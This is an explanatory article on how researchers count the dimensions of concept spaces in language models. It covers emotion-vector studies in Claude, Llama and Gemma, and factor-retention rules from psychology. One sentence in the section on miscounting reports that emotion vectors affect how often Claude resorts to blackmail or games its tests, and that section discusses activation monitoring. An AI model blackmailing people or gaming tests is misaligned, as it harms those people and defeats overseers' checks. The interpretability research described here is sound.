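# Judging how many dimensions a concept space in a neural network really has

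## What does it mean for a concept space to have two dimensions?

A language model represents information about the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, have found that related concepts are often arranged in an orderly way in the space these numbers define. For example, the days of the week form a ring, and emotions line up from unpleasant to pleasant. Researchers often describe such a pattern by its number of dimensions. They might say that the days of the week lie in a plane, or that emotions vary mainly along two axes.

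Psychologists have long made the same kind of claim about human emotion, but they disagree on the number of dimensions. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists published answers ranging from two to 27. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "dimension" can mean several different quantities, each of which can have a different value in the same data.

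### Activations and concept vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and produces 4,608 activations per token at each layer. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the model's state at one token and one layer is a single point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. Neuroscientists do the same with the firing rates of recorded neurons. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call the number of dimensions in the whole space its ambient dimensionality. This number doesn't describe how the activity uses those dimensions.

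Much work on concepts in this space starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept such as honesty as a direction. The simplest recipe for finding the direction is the difference of means. A researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \text{mean activation with the concept} - \text{mean activation without it}$$

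Whatever the two sets share, such as grammar or being stories, cancels out. When no matched opposite exists, a common substitute is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

Emotions have no single opposite, but Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a similar method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they then averaged over its stories and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. Finally, they removed the directions along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text.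 Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma with 205,200 new stories, which gave 171 vectors of 4,608 numbers at every layer.

A concept's direction can depend on the opposite it is set against. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the pair as the unit, and builds vectors for 1,036 pairs of concepts and opposites. The vectors also contain sampling error. With eight stories on each side, a vector sorted unseen stories well, but two vectors computed independently for the same pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Vectors computed from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side had a similarity of 0.99. A vector that detects its concept well can therefore still be too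 noisy for counting dimensions, which depends on placing the concept accurately among its neighbours.

### From vectors to shares of variance

The vectors for a family of concepts form a cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the cloud's shape by building new, uncorrelated variables that "successively maximize variance" (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). PCA first moves the centre of the cloud to zero. It then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until no spread is left.

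In algebra, let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the $n$ centred vectors. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $X^{T}X/n$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$. That component's share of the total is

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \dots}$$

The output is a ranked list of shares. Nothing in the procedure fixes where to stop reading it.

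Two points determine a line and three a plane, so $n$ points span at most $n-1$ dimensions. However large the model, 171 emotion vectors can span at most 170 dimensions, and six can span at most five. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examines six emotions in models that handle both images and text, and reports that the first two components hold 55 to 75% of the variance. Any two of five equal components would hold 40%, so this is weaker evidence for a plane than it may seem. With 171 vectors, each of 170 equal components would hold only 0.6%. Hollowell's first three components hold 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6%, so they clearly stand out, but the first two together still leave about 60% of the variance in the other components.

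### Four meanings of "dimension"

The strictest count is the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) that contains every point. In PCA, this is the number of eigenvalues above zero. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) calls this the "embedding dimension". The count is nearly useless on real activations because noise pushes each point slightly off any plane, so 171 measured vectors will span 170 dimensions almost regardless of their underlying structure.

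Researchers therefore tend to count the components that carry most of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold and, confusingly, also call the result the embedding dimensionality. The participation ratio does without a threshold:

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $n$. If one of the $n$ shrinks, the ratio falls to between $n-1$ and $n$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as "softer" than the strict count. For example, if four components have 50, 30, 10 and 10% of the variance, the points span four dimensions. An 80% threshold keeps two components, a 90% threshold keeps three, and the participation ratio is 2.8.

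All these figures assume that the space is flat. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point along a surface that may curve. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) gives the example of a spiral that winds through ten dimensions. PCA needs several components to capture the spiral, but the distance along it is enough to locate any point. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) argues that a low count from a linear method is evidence that a few coordinates suffice, but a high count is not evidence that many are necessary.

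Language models contain curves of this kind. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text, which it needs to predict line breaks. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components held 95% of the variance among these averages, but the averages follow a single twisting curve, and position along the curve corresponds to the character count. A linear regression predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect), so someone who ran only the regression might have concluded that the model uses a single straight axis.

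The remaining sense of dimension is the number of variables that the network computes with, and the shape of the cloud can be misleading about it. In Llama-3.1-8B the months of the year lie on a circle. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model uses its machinery for ordinary sums to work out which month comes six months after August, rather than rotating halfway around the circle. It adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 into February in later layers. When they inserted activations from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month. In a similar test on the character counts, overwriting the activations within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where Claude broke the line, so in that case the network does use the visible geometry.

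Human colour vision is another case where the number of dimensions in a space doesn't match the number of parts in the mechanism that produces it. Lin and colleagues point out that people's judgements of how similar two hues are fit on a colour wheel. The wheel lies in a two-dimensional plane, and one angle locates a hue on it, but the eye produces this arrangement with three types of cone cell.

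### A circle and a simplex

Points at equal intervals around a circle span a plane, and each of the two principal components accounts for half the variance, so the participation ratio is 2. One angle locates any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. PCA has no preferred axes because any two perpendicular lines through the centre capture the variance equally well. The variables a network computes with could be the angle, both coordinates in the plane or, as with the months, neither.

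Suppose a model represents 27 categories, all equally different from one another. Three equidistant points form a triangle, which fits in a plane, and four form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. Each further point needs one more dimension, so 27 points form a simplex that spans 26 dimensions.

To find the variances, give each category its own axis, with a coordinate of 1 on that axis and 0 on the others, so that every pair of points lies $\sqrt{2}$ apart. After centring, the covariance matrix is

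$$\tfrac{1}{27}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{27}J\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix filled with ones. One eigenvalue is zero and the other 26 all equal 1/27. Each component therefore holds 1/26 of the variance, or 3.8%, and an 80% threshold keeps 21 of them. Software will still print a "first" and a "second" component, but their order is arbitrary and a plot of the two shows under 8% of what there is. Intrinsic dimension hardly applies, because isolated points offer no surface to move along. A name is enough to pick one out.

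*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews earlier work on trained classifiers, in which the representations of the classes converge on the corners of a simplex at the final layer. Later studies found a similar geometry in language models by treating next-token prediction as classification.

Real concept families probably fall between the two figures, and a small change to the simplex suggests why that makes them hard to interpret. If we stretch it in one direction until that direction holds 27% of the variance, the first component dominates any plot and may match a familiar human scale very closely. The other 25 directions hold about 2.9% each and look unimportant. But the categories are as distinct as before, and the participation ratio is still above 10.

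### Number, distribution and description

Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, distinguished three questions that apply to all of these counts. The two psychologists had reported at least 27 dimensions in people's accounts of how short videos made them feel, and critics had described the result as 27 clusters. Cowen and Keltner replied that this confused separate questions. Dimensionality is how many distinct varieties of emotion the data require. Structure is how the states lie along those dimensions, whether in clusters with gaps between them or in continuous gradients. Cowen calls this "distribution" in Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*. Conceptualization is which concepts describe the states best, whether specific ones such as awe or general scales such as valence (how pleasant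 an emotion is) and arousal (how activated).

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Points on a plane can form 27 tight clusters or spread out evenly. Points in a simplex with 27 corners can sit only at the corners, or blends can fill the space between them, with a mixture of awe and fear lying on the edge that joins those two corners. Cowen and Keltner found many dimensions with gradients between them, which fits neither a few smooth dimensions nor many separate categories.

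The weekday ring shows how easily people go from counting dimensions to assuming how activations are distributed within them. On balance, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle over the continuous loop that researchers had assumed, in which late Monday shades into Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for anything in Llama-3.1-8B that occupies the arcs between the days. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the position of the weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. When they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The same movement close to the output layer had a smoother effect, so the result depends partly on where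 in the network one intervenes.

How we describe the dimensions is also independent of how many there are. Suppose a set of emotions lies in a plane with valence and arousal as its axes. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, they run from gloom to excitement and from calm to tension, but the distances between emotions stay the same. Lin and colleagues note more generally that dimensional schemes are not unique, and that treating a statistical dimension as a psychological one takes further evidence. A strong correlation between the first component and human ratings of valence shows that "valence" is a good name for that component, but not how many other components there are.

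### What a wrong count costs

Researchers use concept vectors to monitor models, by projecting activations onto a vector, and to steer them, by adding the vector to the activations. Miscounting a concept's dimensions can cause errors in both. A monitor that records only valence and arousal may give nearly the same two numbers for fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and activated, because the difference between them lies outside that plane. This could matter, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail or games its tests. Steering can also miss dimensions that matter. In the weekday experiments, 99.8% of the variation between clock hours lay outside the weekday plane. Pushing activations along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted, while an equally large push outside the plane, in the direction that separates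 late from early, changed it by one to two hours. Erasing a concept is even riskier. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used a standard classifier to find a subspace for gender in BERT, an older language model. The subspace held as much readable information about gender as the full activations did, but much of that information was also readable outside it, so deleting the subspace would have left much of the concept in place.

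## What have researchers found in the emotion vectors of language models?

In 2026, three research groups examined how language models arrange emotions internally and compared this arrangement with the human scales of valence and arousal. All three found that valence is the most prominent direction. Arousal was harder to find, and "two-dimensional" means something different in each study.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

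Sofroniew and colleagues needed Claude's stories to differ in emotion but in little else, so they used the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for all 171 emotion words. Subtracting the average across emotions then largely removes the subject matter. They also told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through the characters' actions, thoughts and bodily sensations. A vector for "nervous" should therefore reflect more than the presence of that word.

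The similarity between two emotion vectors may still reflect stock gestures in the stories. In two of the five sample stories published for "nervous", and one of the five for "guilty", a character wipes sweaty palms on a pair of jeans. If this pattern runs through the whole dataset, it makes the two vectors more similar for a reason that has little to do with emotion. The researchers removed enough principal components of neutral text to account for half the variance in that text, but acknowledge that some confounds probably remain. They report that their qualitative findings hold without this removal.

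They then ran PCA on the 171 vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first component accounts for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. Hollowell, who repeated the study on Gemma, gives the original shares as about 27% and 14%. Either way, the two components account for about 41% of the variance, so the usual two-dimensional plot leaves out about 59%.

These two shares also limit the participation ratio, which measures how evenly variance is spread across components. No later component can hold more than the second one's 15%, so the ratio is 5.6 if the remaining 59% is as concentrated as possible and 10.8 if it is spread evenly over the other 168 components. By this measure, the emotion vectors have between about six and eleven dimensions.

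To interpret the components, Sofroniew and colleagues compared them with human ratings of valence (pleasure) and arousal from an earlier study, using the 45 words that appeared in both studies. The first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring these correlations shows that the first component accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the valence ratings, and the second for 44% of the variation in the arousal ratings. These estimates are rough because there are so few words, and the 95% confidence interval for the arousal correlation runs from about 0.45 to 0.80.

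The researchers describe arousal as occupying a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. At the layer they plotted, the second component runs from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones, which roughly matches a scale from calm to activated.

The researchers also grouped the full vectors with k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. They show the result for ten clusters, which Claude named.

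| Cluster | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, excited, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, safe, serene |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, grateful, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, triumphant, spiteful, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | playful, amused |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, restless |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
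| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, insulted, stubborn |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | terrified, embarrassed, amazed |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, guilty, nostalgic, infatuated |

K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so the table is no evidence that there are ten kinds of emotion. Which words share a group is more informative. "Proud" is grouped with "spiteful" and "vengeful", which are much less pleasant, and not with "happy". These words have rivalry in common, which neither valence nor arousal measures. This suggests that at least some of the 59% is not noise. The word list is also lopsided, with about two-thirds of the words in the five clusters of mostly unpleasant emotions. PCA counts every word as one point, so a list with dozens of words for fear and despair gives extra weight to whatever separates those words from the rest.

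Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues in which each speaker had an assigned emotion. They then computed one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other speaker. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly perpendicular, yet the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions is much the same in both sets. Claude therefore seems to represent the same arrangement of emotions at least twice, in different directions. This complicates any count of dimensions, because PCA on one set describes how the emotions lie relative to one another but misses many of the directions that the model uses for emotion.

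The researchers say they do not find the geometry particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns texts into vectors without generating anything, might show similar structure in the same stories or even in the bare emotion words. They treat the match with human ratings as a "sanity check" that the vectors capture something about emotion, and were mainly interested in how the vectors affect Claude's behaviour. They call valence and arousal the "primary" dimensions, which fairly describes the two that stand out most, but they don't argue that there are only two.

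### Axes fitted to ratings

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a two-dimensional subspace organises the emotion vectors. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Instead of stories, they used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. PCA then centres the vectors, which cancels the neutral average and leaves each emotion's average minus the average over all emotions, as in the Claude study.

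They then looked for valence and arousal among the components. They asked the model to rate each of the 27 emotion labels on both scales, from −1 to 1, and compared the components with these ratings. In Llama, the first component alone matches the valence ratings well, with a correlation of up to 0.89. No single component matches the arousal ratings as well, and the best correlation is 0.54.

The next step was to combine components. Ridge regression finds the weighted sum of several components that best predicts the ratings, with a penalty that discourages large weights:

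$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \|Z\beta - y\|^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

Here $Z$ holds each emotion's coordinates on the top $k$ components, $y$ holds the ratings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights $\hat{\beta}$ define a direction in activation space. Sun and colleagues fitted one direction to valence and one to arousal, then made the two perpendicular. In Llama, projections onto these axes correlate with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In the two Qwen models, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.97 for valence and 0.79 and 0.81 for arousal.

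These correlations measure how well the axes fit the same 27 emotions that were used to determine them, so some of the improvement comes from having more components to fit with. Without a penalty, a regression on $k$ components would explain, on average, $k/26$ of the variance in 27 random ratings. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62 with ten components and 0.88 with 20. The penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. The effect hardly matters for valence, which one component already captures, but it could account for part of the rise from 0.54 to 0.87 for arousal.

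As a check, Sun and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with human ones from the NRC-VAD lexicon, a large collection of crowdsourced word ratings. The fit for arousal improved in all three models, to 0.95 in Llama, and valence stayed at 0.97. But the axes changed direction. The two versions of the valence axis have a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer, while for arousal the researchers report only that it stays above 0.65. A similarity of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, so the data may not determine the direction of arousal very precisely.

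The second check is more demanding because it uses words that played no part in the fit. Sun and colleagues ran 44,728 English words through Llama, projected the activations onto the axes, and compared the results with the human ratings. The correlation peaks at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The valence axis therefore accounts for half the variation in valence ratings, even though most of the words do not name emotions. The arousal axis accounts for about 5% of the variation in arousal ratings. With so many words, even that is far more than chance would produce, but the axis is a very poor predictor of any particular word's rating.

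Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to missing context, because how arousing a word is depends on the situation and an isolated word has none. This is plausible, and they cite earlier studies with the same asymmetry. But the human raters also judged words without a situation, and their arousal ratings are treated as meaningful in the lexicon. The choice of emotions may also contribute to the weak result. In Llama's own ratings, only sadness and disappointment fall below zero on arousal, and GoEmotions has no category for calm, contentment or boredom. The low end of an axis fitted to these labels is therefore based mostly on two unpleasant emotions, so the axis may capture something closer to dejection than to low arousal.

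### A map shaped like a V

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used the GoEmotions comments but measured the distances between emotions differently. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to choose the emotion in each comment from a shuffled list, and kept only the comments that each model classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. They then kept the categories with at least 100 correct answers, 20 for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, including neutral. For every pair of categories, they trained a simple classifier to tell the model's activations apart and used its accuracy on unseen comments as the distance, reasoning that emotions farther apart are easier to separate.

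The researchers mapped the distances using multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places points so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The two-dimensional map looks like a V, with neutral comments at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Height corresponds roughly to arousal, so arousal increases as emotions become more strongly pleasant or unpleasant. The same shape appeared in Llama 3 70B, a much larger model.

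A V and a circle both need a plane, but they differ in how many coordinates are free to vary. A pleasant emotion can be either calm or excited on a full circle, whereas on a narrow V its valence determines its arousal. If arousal were exactly the square of valence, for example, valence alone would locate every emotion, and the intrinsic dimension would be 1. An ordinary correlation doesn't distinguish the two shapes, because it is zero for both a circle and a symmetrical V. In the Claude study, Claude's own ratings of valence and arousal for the 171 words have a correlation of −0.02, which rules out a straight-line relation but not a V.

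Sun and colleagues describe their emotions as forming a circle, although they used the same collection of comments as Choi and Weber. The treatment of neutral text may explain part of the difference. Choi and Weber plot it as a point on the map, at the bottom of the V, while Sun and colleagues use it only as a baseline. None of Sun and colleagues' 27 emotions has a valence between −0.3 and 0.5 in Llama's ratings, so the middle of their plot is mostly empty.

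Choi and Weber compared the model's map with human ratings from ANEW, a standard set of valence and arousal ratings for English words that covers 17 of the GoEmotions labels. They rotated and scaled the model's map to fit the human one, then repeated the procedure 2,000 times with the labels shuffled. The real map fitted significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of the 80 in Llama 3 70B. This is good evidence that the resemblance is not accidental. However, the test scores both axes together, so a close match on valence could produce a significant result even if arousal contributed little.

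The two-dimensional map leaves out a great deal, judging by the participation ratio. The ratio is about 17 in Gemma, where 20 categories can span at most 19 dimensions, and between 9 and 14 in Mistral, where the maximum is 15. Gemma's emotion vectors are therefore spread almost as evenly as the corners of a simplex.

The way Choi and Weber measured distance probably inflates this figure. Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy at every layer. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, a pair of fairly distinct emotions and a pair of very distinct ones receive nearly the same distance. Points at nearly equal distances form something close to a simplex, however the activations are arranged. The ratio stayed high when Choi and Weber tried a different conversion from accuracy to distance, but that conversion only turns 90% into 80% and leaves 100% unchanged. They also repeated the maps using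 the cosine distance between average activations, which doesn't level off once emotions are easy to tell apart, and again found a match with the human ratings.

The researchers looked for axes that stand out from noise and variation unrelated to the task, which they think make up most of the spread. They do not claim that the space has few dimensions. They compared the drop from each eigenvalue to the next with the drops in shuffled data. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the first component stood out significantly, and they interpret it as a valence-like axis. Beyond that, the tests did not identify a definite number of dimensions. Two axes make a readable map that resembles the human one, but this test regularly supports only one of them.

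Choi and Weber also tested whether the space is curved. They compared ordinary MDS with Isomap, a variant that measures distance in short steps from neighbour to neighbour and so follows a curved surface instead of cutting across it. They scored both methods on trustworthiness, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many of a point's neighbours on the map were also its neighbours in the original data. On one-dimensional maps, Isomap raised the median score by 0.16 in Gemma and 0.13 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the methods differed by less than 0.03. A V should produce this pattern because Isomap can straighten it into a single line from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant, whereas ordinary MDS has to fold one arm onto the other or lose the height. In two dimensions, the V fits without straightening.

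The other sign of curvature is less convincing. For most pairs in Gemma, the route through neighbours was between 1 and 1.8 times as long as the straight line. But even without curvature, 20 equidistant points would give a ratio of 1 for pairs linked as neighbours and about 2 or more for the others. Choi and Weber conclude that the emotion spaces are "almost Euclidean", or nearly flat, and that linear methods are adequate for studying them. A flat space can have any number of dimensions, so this conclusion supports using tools such as PCA but doesn't imply that two dimensions are enough.

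When the models misclassified a comment, its activations tended to lie close to the boundary between the correct emotion and the chosen one. If Gemma labelled a sad comment as disappointed, for example, the comment's activations would tend to lie near the boundary between sadness and disappointment rather than resemble those of other comments about disappointment. The regions between categories are therefore not empty, which fits gradients better than isolated clusters, although comments that confuse a model may simply be ambiguous.

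### What "two-dimensional" means in each study

| | Sofroniew and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Choi and Weber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories written by the model | Reddit comments | Reddit comments the model classified correctly |
| Categories | 171 | 27 | 20 or 16 |
| How the two dimensions arise | Components with the most variance | Directions fitted to two sets of ratings | Best flat map of the distances |
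| Match with human valence | 0.81 on 45 words | 0.71 on 44,728 words | Tested jointly with arousal |
| Match with human arousal | 0.66 on 45 words | 0.23 on 44,728 words | Tested jointly with valence |

The three studies agree on valence across models from several companies, invented stories and real comments, and very different methods. Arousal appears in some form in all three, but it spreads over several components and matches human ratings less closely than valence does wherever the researchers measured it separately. The studies are not fully independent, since two of them share a dataset with few calm emotions.

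The studies don't contradict one another on the number of dimensions, because they count different things. In the Claude study, the two dimensions are the largest of 170, and the size of the rest is known. Sun and colleagues found two axes because they searched for directions that predict two sets of ratings, valence and arousal. Such directions exist whether they hold most of the variance or very little. The researchers suggest adding a third scale, dominance (the sense of being in control), with which the same procedure would return a three-dimensional subspace. The procedure can show that valence and arousal are readable from the vectors, but not that nothing else is. Choi and Weber's map has two dimensions because they set MDS to produce two, and their own analysis of the eigenvalues shows that the full space is diffuse.

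*Emotions Where Art Thou*, an earlier study by Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), reports a "low-dimensional" emotional manifold in Llama 3.1 8B and other models, although the space it uses for comparing datasets has 50 dimensions. That is few compared with the thousands of coordinates in each activation, but many for a study of nine emotion categories, whose averages can span at most eight dimensions. The other 42 or more must describe differences among sentences that express the same emotion, because the researchers applied their version of PCA to individual sentences rather than to one average per emotion.

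They also named the axes differently, reading the first component as valence, the second as dominance and the fourth as arousal, based on which emotions lay at each end. Having just nine categories leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Happiness and surprise lie at one end of both the first and second components, and fear lies at the other end of both, so the order of the emotions gives only slight grounds for calling one valence and the other dominance.

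## How do psychologists decide how many factors to keep, and how well do their rules work?

Of the three groups that studied emotion vectors, only Choi and Weber tested how many axes stand out from noise, and their tests did not give a clear number. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with questionnaires. For example, if 500 people answer 60 questions about their moods and habits, how many underlying traits, or factors, do the answers reflect? Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, warn that keeping too few factors merges different traits, while keeping too many adds factors that rest on one or two questions. Psychologists call the choice of how many to keep "factor retention" and have devised dozens of rules for it.

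### The common factor model

Factor analysis assumes that answers correlate because they share hidden causes. People who report poor sleep may also report poor appetite, for example, because low mood affects both. The common factor model describes one person's answers as

$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ holds the answers to $p$ questions, or items, and $f$ holds the person's values on $k$ unobserved factors. The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, which specify how strongly each item depends on each factor. Whatever is specific to a single item, including measurement error, goes into $\varepsilon$. If all items and factors have a variance of 1 and the factors are uncorrelated, the model predicts that the correlation matrix of the items is

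$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^{T} + \Psi$$

The matrix $\Psi$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds each item's unique variance. The rest of an item's variance, which psychologists call its communality, comes from the factors.

PCA has no counterpart to $\Psi$. Its components are weighted sums of the items, and together they reproduce all of the variance, including the variance specific to each item and measurement error. Factors have to explain only the variance that the items share.

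The model determines the factors only up to a rotation. Let $R$ be any rotation matrix, so that $RR^{T} = I$. If we replace the loadings $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda R$, the predicted correlations stay the same:

$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^{T} = \Lambda RR^{T}\Lambda^{T} = \Lambda\Lambda^{T}$$

Every rotation therefore fits equally well, and more data doesn't help researchers choose between them. They usually pick one that is easy to interpret, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. The number of factors, $k$, doesn't depend on this choice.

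### An example with six items

Suppose three items ask about worry and three about boredom. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.6, and items on different topics don't correlate. Two uncorrelated factors reproduce this pattern exactly if each has loadings of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) on its own three items. Two of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues are 2.2 and the other four are 0.4. They add up to six because each of the six items has a variance of 1.

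If we knew the items' unique variances, we could subtract them from the diagonal of the correlation matrix and count the factors as the number of nonzero eigenvalues left. Here each item has a unique variance of 0.4, and subtracting it leaves $\Lambda\Lambda^{T}$, whose eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.8 and four zeros, so there are two factors. In practice, researchers know neither the unique variances nor the exact correlations, so Lim and Jahng (2019), in *Determining the Number of Factors Using Parallel Analysis and Its Recent Variants*, regard any count from sample eigenvalues as a heuristic without a strict mathematical justification.

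If worry and boredom are related, so that items on different topics correlate at 0.3, the first two eigenvalues change to 3.1 and 1.3, and the other four stay at 0.4. The first component is now an average of all six items and captures what the two topics have in common. The second component is the contrast between worry and boredom, and it captures only what remains. There are still two factors, correlated at 0.5, but the second is easier to miss. If the correlation between items on different topics rose to 0.45, the second eigenvalue would fall to 0.85.

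Psychologists can also choose different axes for the same six items. One might describe the items with two correlated factors, worry and boredom. Another might prefer two uncorrelated factors: general unease, with a loading of 0.67 on every item, and a contrast between worry and boredom, with loadings of 0.39 on the worry items and −0.39 on the boredom items. Both descriptions predict the same correlations between the items.

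### Kaiser's rule and the scree plot

The best-known rule, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1960, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one. The reasoning is that a factor should account for more variance than a single item does. With exact correlations, the rule finds both factors in the first two versions of the example, but misses the second factor when its eigenvalue falls to 0.85.

Its more common error is to keep too many factors. Imagine $p$ items that have nothing to do with one another. The true eigenvalues are then all exactly one. But in a sample of $n$ people, some items correlate slightly by chance, and PCA gathers these chance correlations into the first components. Braeken and van Assen use a result from random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers. In pure noise, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between two edges:

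$$\left(1 - \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(1 + \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

With 10 items and 300 people, the eigenvalues of pure noise range from about 0.67 to 1.40. About half of them lie above one, so Kaiser's rule keeps about five factors when there are none. A larger sample barely helps, because it narrows the range but still leaves about half of the eigenvalues above one. When Braeken and van Assen simulated pure noise with eight or more items, the rule kept more than two factors every time.

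Many researchers still use it, partly because it is the default in common statistics programs such as SPSS and SAS. *How many factors to retain in exploratory factor analysis* (2025), a review of recent simulation studies, recommends that researchers think more carefully about such simple heuristics.

Raymond Cattell's scree plot, from 1966, uses the shape of the whole list of eigenvalues instead of a fixed cut-off. The researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, finds the elbow where a steep slope turns into a nearly flat tail, and keeps the components before it. Cattell named the tail after the rubble at the foot of a cliff. In the uncorrelated version of the example, the elbow is obvious because the eigenvalues fall from 2.2 to 0.4 after the second component. In the correlated version, they fall by 1.8 after the first component and by 0.9 after the second, so one reader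 might keep one factor and another two. *Risky Business*, a study of factor analysis in survey research, describes Kaiser's rule as "quick and dirty" and the scree test as "subjective".

### Parallel analysis

In 1965 John Horn suggested comparing each eigenvalue with what noise would produce in a dataset of the same size. His method, parallel analysis, works as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and rank them from largest to smallest.
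2. Generate random, unrelated numbers for the same number of items and people. Some researchers instead shuffle each item's real answers among the people, which breaks the correlations but keeps the distribution of answers.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the random data, and repeat this a hundred times or more.
4. For each rank, take the mean or the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues as a threshold.
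5. Starting with the largest real eigenvalue, keep components as long as each one exceeds the threshold for its rank. Stop at the first that does not.

In Braeken and van Assen's simulations of pure noise, parallel analysis with the 95th percentile correctly found no factors about 95% of the time.

When parallel analysis errs on data with real factors, it typically keeps too few. Eigenvalues always add up to the number of items, so a large first eigenvalue leaves less for the others. In the correlated example, the first is 3.1 out of a total of six, so the other five average 0.58. In random data, those five would average slightly under one. The thresholds from random data are therefore too high from the second factor on. The problem is worst when factors are strongly correlated and have few items each. In an example from Braeken and van Assen, with a sample of 200 people and four factors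 that correlate at 0.6 and have five items each, parallel analysis kept only one factor.

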